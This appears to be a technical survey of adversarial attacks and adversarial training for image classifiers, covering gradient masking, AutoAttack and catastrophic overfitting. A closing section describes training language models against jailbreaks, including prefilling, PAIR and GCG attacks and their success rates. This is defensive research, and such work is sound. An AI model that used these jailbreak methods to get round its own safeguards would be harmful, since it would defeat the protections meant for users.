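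Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence processes the image through a long loop before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of every pass, so fifty passes with a derivative of 0.5 scale the gradient by about 10^−15, and fifty with a derivative of 1.5 scale it by more than 600 million. To avoid differentiating through the loop, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged. The attack then searches over z and computes gradients through only h and the classifier.

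With these remedies, the attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. Some of the papers had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences without it.

### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest a gradient attack is failing:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
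- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- Some images survive an attack with an unlimited budget.

The last two signs follow from the geometry of the ball. A larger ball contains every perturbation in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so true robust accuracy is zero.

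These tests can miss masking, and a positive result does not identify the cause. For example, the ten-step attack of Rajhans and Khawarev did less damage than FGSM because its steps were too short, not because the gradients were wrong.

### When confidence removes the gradient

Gradients can also disappear from a model that has no defence at all. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient simplifies to

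∇_x L = p_w (∇_x z_w − ∇_x z_y)

where w is the wrong class and p_w is its probability. The bracket gives the useful direction, and p_w shrinks exponentially as the gap between the logits grows.

| Logits (correct, wrong) | p_w | Move under a signed step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.27 | α |
| (10, 0) | 0.000045 | α |
| (18.5, −18.1) | 1.3 × 10^−16 | α |
| (49.2, −48.6) | 3.4 × 10^−43, computed as 0 | 0 |

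The signed step ignores the size of the gradient, so it works in the first three rows. In the last row, p_w is far below 1.2 × 10^−38, the smallest number that the usual 32-bit format stores at full precision. The computer returns zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack does not move, however many steps it takes.

The last two rows come from real images. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They used ordinary training, but the task was so easy that some networks produced enormous logits. They then attacked 1,000 images, half showing filled bubbles and half showing blank ones. The next table gives the accuracy of one network, a ResNet-20 whose training data included ambiguous marks.

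| Attack and loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD, margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255, any pixel can take any value, yet PGD still left 16.6% of the images correctly classified. In a separate count on the same network, the gradient was zero at the first step for 179 of 1,000 bubbles, close to the share still classified correctly. With the margin loss, the attack made the network misclassify every image at the smallest budget. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is the bracketed term in the formula without the factor p_w, so the attack follows the same direction and avoids the rounding.

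A second ResNet-20, trained without the ambiguous marks, kept 100% accuracy under PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at every budget, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 255/255. This is an extreme case of the first warning sign. Zero gradients do not fully explain it, because Mahmood and colleagues found a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 images, which should have stopped FGSM as well. The FGSM runs may have computed the gradient differently.

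In 2020, Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale using a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all its logits by the same constant changes no prediction, so it cannot change the true robust accuracy. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack work much better.

### Losses with a useful gradient

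The margin loss, max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y, avoids the softmax altogether. Its value still grows or shrinks with the logits, so a sufficiently extreme scale could cause numerical problems here too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged.

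| Logits, correct class first | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 5, 1 | 0.066 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 90, 60, 50, 10 | 9 × 10^−14 | −30 | −0.75 |

The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. For the logits in the first row, the margin loss lowers the correct logit and raises the runner-up with equal weight. DLR gives the runner-up's logit a weight of 0.25, the third class's −0.19 and the correct class's only −0.06. It therefore mainly raises the runner-up relative to the third class, which helps if the runner-up is the easiest class to reach.

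Croce and Hein also tried DLR and Auto-PGD on their 43 models. The table below gives the average robust accuracies. The first row is the version of ordinary PGD that most often did best, which uses momentum and steps of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule on these models. The margin loss and DLR had similar averages, but on some models the margin loss did much worse, leaving accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did. It never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

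These averages also limit the claim of Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD is a first-order attack, since it uses only the target model's gradients, yet it found errors that well-tuned PGD had missed. The claim would be more accurate if it applied to first-order attacks in general, with the attacker free to choose the loss and the steps.

### Trying other classes and other starts

Even with a good gradient, an untargeted attack can go in the wrong direction. It starts by moving towards the class that looks most promising near the image, even if another class has a closer decision boundary in a different direction. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways around this problem.

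The multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues makes a separate run for each wrong class t, maximising the logit difference z_t − z_y, where y is the true class. Because each run has its own target, the runs cannot all move towards the same wrong class. This takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet, or 99,900 steps if each run has 100. If the total number of steps is fixed, each class gets fewer steps as the number of classes grows.

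Tashiro and colleagues changed the starting points instead. As Antoniou and colleagues describe the method, the attack picks a random direction in the space of outputs, spends its first few steps moving the logits that way, and then maximises its usual loss. One restart might begin by raising the logits for "ship" and "frog" while lowering the one for "truck", and the next might do the opposite. Unlike random pixel noise, this gives the restarts different starting outputs.

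The guided margin attack of Sriramanan and colleagues aims for a similar effect in a single run. It starts from a random corner of the cube and takes signed steps to maximise

max_{j≠y} p_j(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖_2²

The first two terms are a margin between probabilities. The last term is the guidance, which rewards any change from the model's output on the clean image. Its weight λ falls steadily to zero during the attack, so the final steps maximise the margin alone.

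The guidance pushes each class in proportion to how much its probability has changed so far. Suppose the clean output is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with the correct class first, and the current output is (0.50, 0.28, 0.22). The second class is still the runner-up, but the third has gained the most.

| λ | Weight on correct class | Weight on second class | Weight on third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
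| 5 | −2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With strong guidance, the attack moves towards the third class, which it would not do using the margin alone. As λ falls, the attack returns to whichever rival is then strongest, so it continues towards the third class if that class has overtaken the second.

Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum and argue that the extra term smooths the loss. They show a smoother loss surface for a model trained on FGSM examples, a kind of training that often causes gradient masking. However, the attack uses probabilities, whose gradients also vanish when the model is almost certain, so it would not have moved the most confident ballot images. Their formula measures the change from the clean image, but their pseudocode measures it from the noisy starting point, so the guidance in the pseudocode has no effect on the first step.

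The guided margin attack takes its guidance entirely from the target model, so it needs no second model. Antoniou and colleagues still counted it among the strongest attacks with 100 steps and one start when they introduced their own method in 2022. Their method switches between losses during a single run, because each loss fails on different models. Switching beat the corresponding single-loss attacks on all 25 robust models they tested: 15 for CIFAR-10, six for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. It also beat the guided margin attack in most cases. These comparisons used the same number of steps, so extra computation cannot explain the gain. They observed that the attack visited points farther apart when it switched losses, and that switching worked better than two other ways of combining them.

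### How Auto-PGD sets its steps

Auto-PGD removes the choice of step size from the person running the attack. The only setting left is the total number of steps. It begins with a step of 2ε, which takes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient across the whole ball to a boundary. After the first update, it adds momentum:

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75 (u − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

Here u is the point an ordinary projected step would reach, and P is the projection. A quarter of the previous move carries over into the next one.

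The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

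The second condition guards against cycles. After each halving, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The step size stays at 2ε only if at least 17 of the first 22 updates raise the loss. Halving at every checkpoint would reduce the step size to ε/8 after 70 updates and ε/128 after 99.

The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so a longer run explores for longer before it settles. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run therefore differ from a complete 100-step run. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher loss by the end, whereas the loss under PGD with a fixed step levelled off early. They also compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with three step sizes. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and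 35 with DLR. Doldo and colleagues reported contrary results in 2025, but those results need to be replicated before they can overturn this finding.

Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best. Long steps can help there by moving the attack out of a flat region, but they can also move it into one, which may have happened in the ballot study. At ε = 255/255, the first step turns pixels fully black or white. If the network is just as confident about the new image, the gradient is zero again. That could explain why Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did worse at large budgets than at small ones.

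### AutoAttack and the published defences

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two attacks that search in other ways. Its four parts are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, in nine runs, each aimed at a different wrong class.
- FAB, which approximates the model as linear and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
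- Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, matters most when misleading gradients weaken the other three attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine target classes per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet.

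When Croce and Hein re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of 13 models fell by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the original evaluations had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues but still fell short. Croce and Hein blamed the need to tune each attack by hand. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

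Researchers largely adopted AutoAttack as a first test of a defence. By 2022, according to Antoniou and colleagues, RobustBench had helped to establish a routine in which developers run AutoAttack first, then design adaptive attacks aimed at their model's specific weaknesses. Later work still uses these tools. In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues described Auto-PGD as a state-of-the-art white-box attack and gave 70.69% as the robust accuracy of a recent leading defence for CIFAR-10.

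The standard settings also do not fully suit their ballot networks, which have only two classes. DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four because its denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits instead of the third-largest alone. AutoAttack's main remedy for saturated cross-entropy is therefore unavailable in its published form. Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator of DLR, which is the margin loss.

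### A robust result that did not last

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, tested whether training an image classifier with reinforcement learning (RL) could make its gradients less useful to an attacker. During training, the program picks a class at random half the time and otherwise draws one from the model's predicted probabilities, then gives a reward if the class is correct. They compared a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way with one trained normally, and also trained both kinds with FGSM examples.

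| Attack | Ordinary | RL | Ordinary with FGSM examples | RL with FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l_2, ε = 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network, l_2, ε = 7 | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| PGD, l_∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, l_∞, ε = 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
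| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

Perturbations made on the ordinary network left the RL network with only 8.29% accuracy within the same budget (second row). This black-box attack beat the white-box attack in the first row, which is the second warning sign. RL training therefore did not make the network as robust as the first row alone suggests.

The l_∞ results lower the bound further. Changing all 3,072 values by 16/255 gives a perturbation of l_2 length about 3.5, so the l_∞ ball of radius 16/255 fits inside the l_2 ball of radius 7. The RL network's true robust accuracy in the l_2 ball is therefore at most 4.18%, although its measured accuracy after 250 steps of PGD was 55.77%. By the same argument, the RL network trained with FGSM examples has a robust accuracy of at most 8.49%, compared with the 48.63% in the first row.

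Zou and colleagues accept that RL training hides adversarial examples without removing them. They attribute the effect to small gradients that keep changing direction. During the l_2 attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the RL network. Small gradients cannot have shortened the steps, because l_2 PGD normalises each step. A negative cosine means the attack tends to double back, so its fixed steps of 0.3 may have been too long. A run with shrinking steps would test this.

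They credit AutoAttack's adaptive methods for the fall from 55.77% to 16.71%, but the two figures may not be comparable. They give AutoAttack's budget for CIFAR-10 as 7.0 without naming the norm. The Auto-PGD results are close to those of l_∞ PGD at 8/255, and the ordinary network did better against Auto-PGD than against l_2 PGD, so AutoAttack probably used an l_∞ budget of about that size. Much of the fall would then come from a change in the allowed perturbations rather than a stronger attack.

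The combination of RL and FGSM examples looks more promising at the smaller l_∞ budget. It beat ordinary training with FGSM examples by 13 points under PGD at 8/255, and by about the same amount under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so masked gradients alone would not explain the gain. But RL training took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training, and the gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training was slightly ahead under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Zou and colleagues left attacks designed for RL-trained models to future work, so the combined method has not yet been through the second stage of the usual evaluation.

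## Attacks of one to ten steps inside training, 2018 to 2026

An evaluator attacks each test image once, so even 1,000 steps may be practical. Adversarial training attacks every batch of images in every epoch (one pass through the training set), so it needs a much shorter attack, typically of one to ten steps. Fewer steps save computing time, but training against a weak attack can produce a model that resists only that attack.

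### What each attack step costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. After K steps, updating the weights takes one more forward and backward pass. Each update therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes, compared with one pair in ordinary training.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 has 391 updates. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed several training methods on the same type of graphics card, and their timings can be used to check the formula.

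| Attack steps K | Pairs of passes per update | Pairs per epoch | Predicted seconds per epoch | Measured seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 391 | | 13.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 782 | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| 7 | 8 | 3,128 | 104.6 | 104.9 |
| 10 | 11 | 4,301 | 143.9 | |

The first measured time comes from Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training, which also needs only one forward and one backward pass per update. It uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. Each epoch takes little computation, but the method needs more epochs.

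### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues found that a single signed step can work in training if it starts from a random point in the ball. For each batch, their algorithm draws a random start, takes a step of 1.25ε, clips the result to the ball and updates the weights on the perturbed images. The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with 50 PGD steps and 10 restarts.

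| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

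Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training is as effective as PGD training. Their best one-step result matches the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker attack. But seven-step training with the same modern schedule was 4.6 percentage points more robust than their one-step training.

The schedule also explains most of the reported reduction in training time. The original seven-step training code took 4,966 minutes on the hardware used. A learning rate that rises and then falls, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network reduced this to 69 minutes with the same number of attack steps. Reducing the attack to one step then cut the time by a further factor of 5.7. One-step training took 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with 17.5 minutes for seven-step training.

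Wong and colleagues computed the robustness of small MNIST networks exactly instead of relying on an attack. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of images were provably safe after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy task.

### How the collapse happens

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then suddenly loses almost all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues probably failed this way.

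Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse around epoch 23 of a CIFAR-10 run. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 25 batches and found that the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse, so someone watching only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well.

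The cause is that the loss curves inside the ball, while FGSM relies on it being nearly linear there. Suppose the loss has risen by 4t(1 − t) at a fraction t of the way from the image to the corner FGSM chooses. The gradient at the image points towards the corner, but the loss at the corner is the same as at the image. PGD with steps of ε/4 would reach the peak, a rise of 1, after two steps.

Training against FGSM only penalizes the loss at the corner of the ball that the attack reaches. The network can reduce that loss by lowering it throughout the ball, which makes the network robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. In the second case, the network is in effect training on harmless images, which explains why clean accuracy rises.

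If the loss curves slightly more, the FGSM step can even lower it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a few examples whose loss falls in this way before the collapse begins, and introduces a penalty on them to prevent the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured curvature with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed.

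Even a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters can fail like this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained such a network, and one filter became an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero after the collapse raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### Why a random start helps

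Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to the variety of perturbations it produces. A step of ε from the clean image always ends at a corner of the cube, whereas a random start also produces perturbations inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten PGD steps and moving every perturbation to a corner before updating the weights. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary ten-step training, so training does not need perturbations inside the cube.

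They argue that the random start works because it makes the perturbation shorter. Some coordinates start on the wrong side and do not reach the boundary. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the root-mean-square change per coordinate after a step of size α ≤ 2ε is

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

This equals 0.82ε for a step of ε, 0.89ε for 1.25ε, and ε for 2ε. The step of 2ε takes every coordinate to the boundary, which removes the benefit. This agrees with the zero in the table for a step of 16/255.

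A shorter step from the clean image should then work as well as a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM steps of 7/255, no random start and early stopping, and got 45.35% robust accuracy. They got 45.60% with the random start, and only 36.35% with the full FGSM step of 8/255. Shorter perturbations keep the attack where the loss is closer to linear, but they do not prevent the loss from becoming nonlinear at larger budgets. Training with the random start still collapsed at ε = 10/255.

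### Penalising misaligned gradients

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for curvature to the training loss:

Ω = average over (x, y) and η of [ 1 − cos(∇_x L(f(x), y), ∇_x L(f(x + η), y)) ]

where η is a random point in the l_∞ ball. Training minimises the loss on FGSM examples plus λΩ, with λ = 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. An alignment of 0.95 gives a penalty of 0.05, and an alignment of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.95. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce it by making them smaller.

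The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs without early stopping. The test attack again used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Approximate pairs of passes per update | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 6 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two PGD steps | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
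| Ten PGD steps | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, but training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone, roughly as long as with five-step PGD. It is slower because its penalty already contains a gradient, so updating the weights requires backpropagation through a gradient computation. At 8/255, two-step PGD training gave slightly more robustness in about half the time. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step training also collapsed in some runs.

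At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.54% for GradAlign and 42.80% for random-start training. GradAlign was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin.

The failure also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, training with a random start collapsed at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255. Training with a random start did collapse in the single run at 6/255, which contradicts the usual advice to use a random start.

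### How training changes the number of steps needed

Before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step was nearly as good as many. An epoch later, one step was useless, although the architecture, the images and the budget had not changed. None of these, therefore, determines how many steps an attack needs.

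A few extra steps may not be enough to detect the problem. Pan's collapsed network appeared to keep 86% accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255, but ten steps broke it. Three such steps can move each coordinate by at most 6/255. That limit probably does not fully explain the high score, because Wong and colleagues found that successful perturbations tend to lie farther inside the ball on collapsed networks than on robust ones. Pan attributes the score to gradient masking.

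Wong and colleagues used five PGD steps on one training batch to decide when to stop training, which rescued some failing runs. With early stopping, the run whose attack started from the clean image kept 38.86% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14%. A short check can therefore limit the loss of robust accuracy, but the final test should use a much stronger attack than training did.

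### Preventing the failure, 2022 to 2026

Later work has looked for remedies that need less computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the logits at neighbouring points instead of the gradients, which halved GradAlign's training time. They then dropped the alignment term and only added noise to the images. Other methods reviewed in *SORA* (2026) penalise irregular examples or adjust the step size during training.

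Researchers have also proposed more explanations for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares FGSM perturbations to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular output. Both explanations are consistent with a network that recognises FGSM perturbations without becoming robust, but the loss of shared features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

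In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty training methods using the same networks and schedules, with no extra data. The table shows average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for some of these methods. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, and LIET removes label information that can cause a collapse.

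| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 min |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 min |
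| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

LIET came within 0.5 points of the best PGD result on every dataset and took about 40% as long. NuAT did equally well on CIFAR-10 but much worse on the harder datasets, so a remedy tuned on CIFAR-10 may not work as well on harder data. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would strengthen the result.

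The FGSM row avoids a score near zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against ten PGD steps during training, usually one from before a collapse. Pan and Yao say that they gave all methods averaged weights, yet they list a separate PGD row without them, so the fair baseline for the fast methods is PGD with weight averaging. They do not give the number of PGD steps, but PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training, which corresponds to roughly six steps. Seven and ten are the other common choices in the studies here.

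### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's 2026 study explains why training does not repair a collapsed network. Pan kept a running average of the weights, with each update replacing 0.05% of the average. The latest 75 updates therefore made up only 3.7% of it, and the averaged network stayed robust throughout the collapse.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, minimizing it does little to move the weights back.

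The remedy for collapse is to replace the weights with their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that also penalises differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, and none collapsed with it. With the rule, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, almost equal to that of PGD training with weight averaging, and training took about half as long.

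The evidence for the reset itself is limited. It took effect in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the good results on those datasets come from the underlying method. The reset also cannot fix plain FGSM training, in which the average eventually collapses too. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and lowered the final result from 50.61% to 7.94%.

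### Perturbing the inside of a language model

Short PGD attacks are now also used to train language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Text attacks search over discrete tokens (words or parts of words), which is slow. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common method, can need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack. PGD can avoid this search by directly changing the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model.

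Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb every token embedding in a harmful request. Writing ŷ for the harmful answer, the attack repeats

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + α sign(∇_δ log f(ŷ | x + δ_t))

to make that answer more likely. It takes ten steps, and each token's perturbation must stay in an l_2 ball with a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding size. Training then makes a safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely under the perturbation, and one version also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The signed step is an unusual choice for an l_2 ball, where attacks normally use the normalised gradient.

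This training needed 299 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report robustness of up to 100% against text attacks. However, they tested only 40 harmful requests, so even if none succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 7% at the 95% confidence level. Attacks that append tokens also fall outside the ball used in training, so the robustness to text attacks is an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

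Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb hidden activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. They attack four layers at once, each with its own l_2 budget. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

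| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Relative training computation | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The PGD version perturbs both embeddings and hidden activations, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of perturbing hidden activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found prompts that still jailbroke the trained model. On Llama 2, their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

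Studies from 2026 still use short attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 PGD steps and an l_2 budget of 6.0 on the embeddings and three hidden layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight steps and a budget of 2.0 at four layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses ten steps and a budget of 0.05. These budgets are not directly comparable because activations differ in scale between models and layers.

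The first two setups also update the weights more than once per attack, four times after 16 steps in the first and twice after eight in the second. If m updates share one perturbation made in K steps, each update takes (K + m)/m pairs of passes instead of K + 1. Both setups then need five pairs per update, rather than 17 and nine.

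## Using other models' gradients in place of the target's: transfer and ensembles, 2016 to 2026

An attacker who lacks the target model's gradient can use the gradient of a second model, often called a surrogate. The linear approximation shows how much less effective this makes a single step.

### What a second gradient is worth on one step

Let g be the target's gradient and v the second model's. A signed step along v sets δ = ε sign(v). Each coordinate where the signs of g and v agree raises the target's loss by ε|g_i|, and each coordinate where they disagree lowers it by ε|g_i|. If a is the share of ‖g‖_1 on the coordinates whose signs agree, the gain is

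g·δ = ε(a‖g‖_1 − (1 − a)‖g‖_1) = ε(2a − 1)‖g‖_1

If g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), v = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the signs of g and v agree on the first and third coordinates, so a = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The gain is 0.04, half the 0.08 that the target's own signs would give. The step gains nothing when a is 0.5 and lowers the target's loss when a is below 0.5.

Since a cannot exceed 1, a second model's gradient cannot improve on an accurate gradient of the target for one small step. It can still help if the attacker has no access to the target's gradient, or if that gradient is misleading, as it was for the network that Zou and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. Attackers with some access to the target can also combine the two sources, by refining a transferred guess with queries or by adding a second model's gradient to the target's own.

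A second gradient is also necessary when one perturbation has to fool several models. To first order, the signed step along the average gradient gives the largest average gain. With the g and v above, the average gradient is (0.4, −0.05, 0.15), so the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which gains 0.08 on the first model and 0.04 on the second. A signed step along v, the second model's gradient, gains 0.04 and 0.06. Using the average gradient therefore raises the average gain from 0.05 to 0.06 but lowers the gain on the second model.

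### Gradients that are nearly perpendicular

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first extensive study of transfer between large ImageNet models. It used three ResNets, a GoogLeNet and a VGG-16, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Most untargeted perturbations transferred, even though the gradients of different models were almost perpendicular. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by the alignment of perturbations with the models' weights, but Liu and colleagues concluded that this does not hold for ImageNet models.

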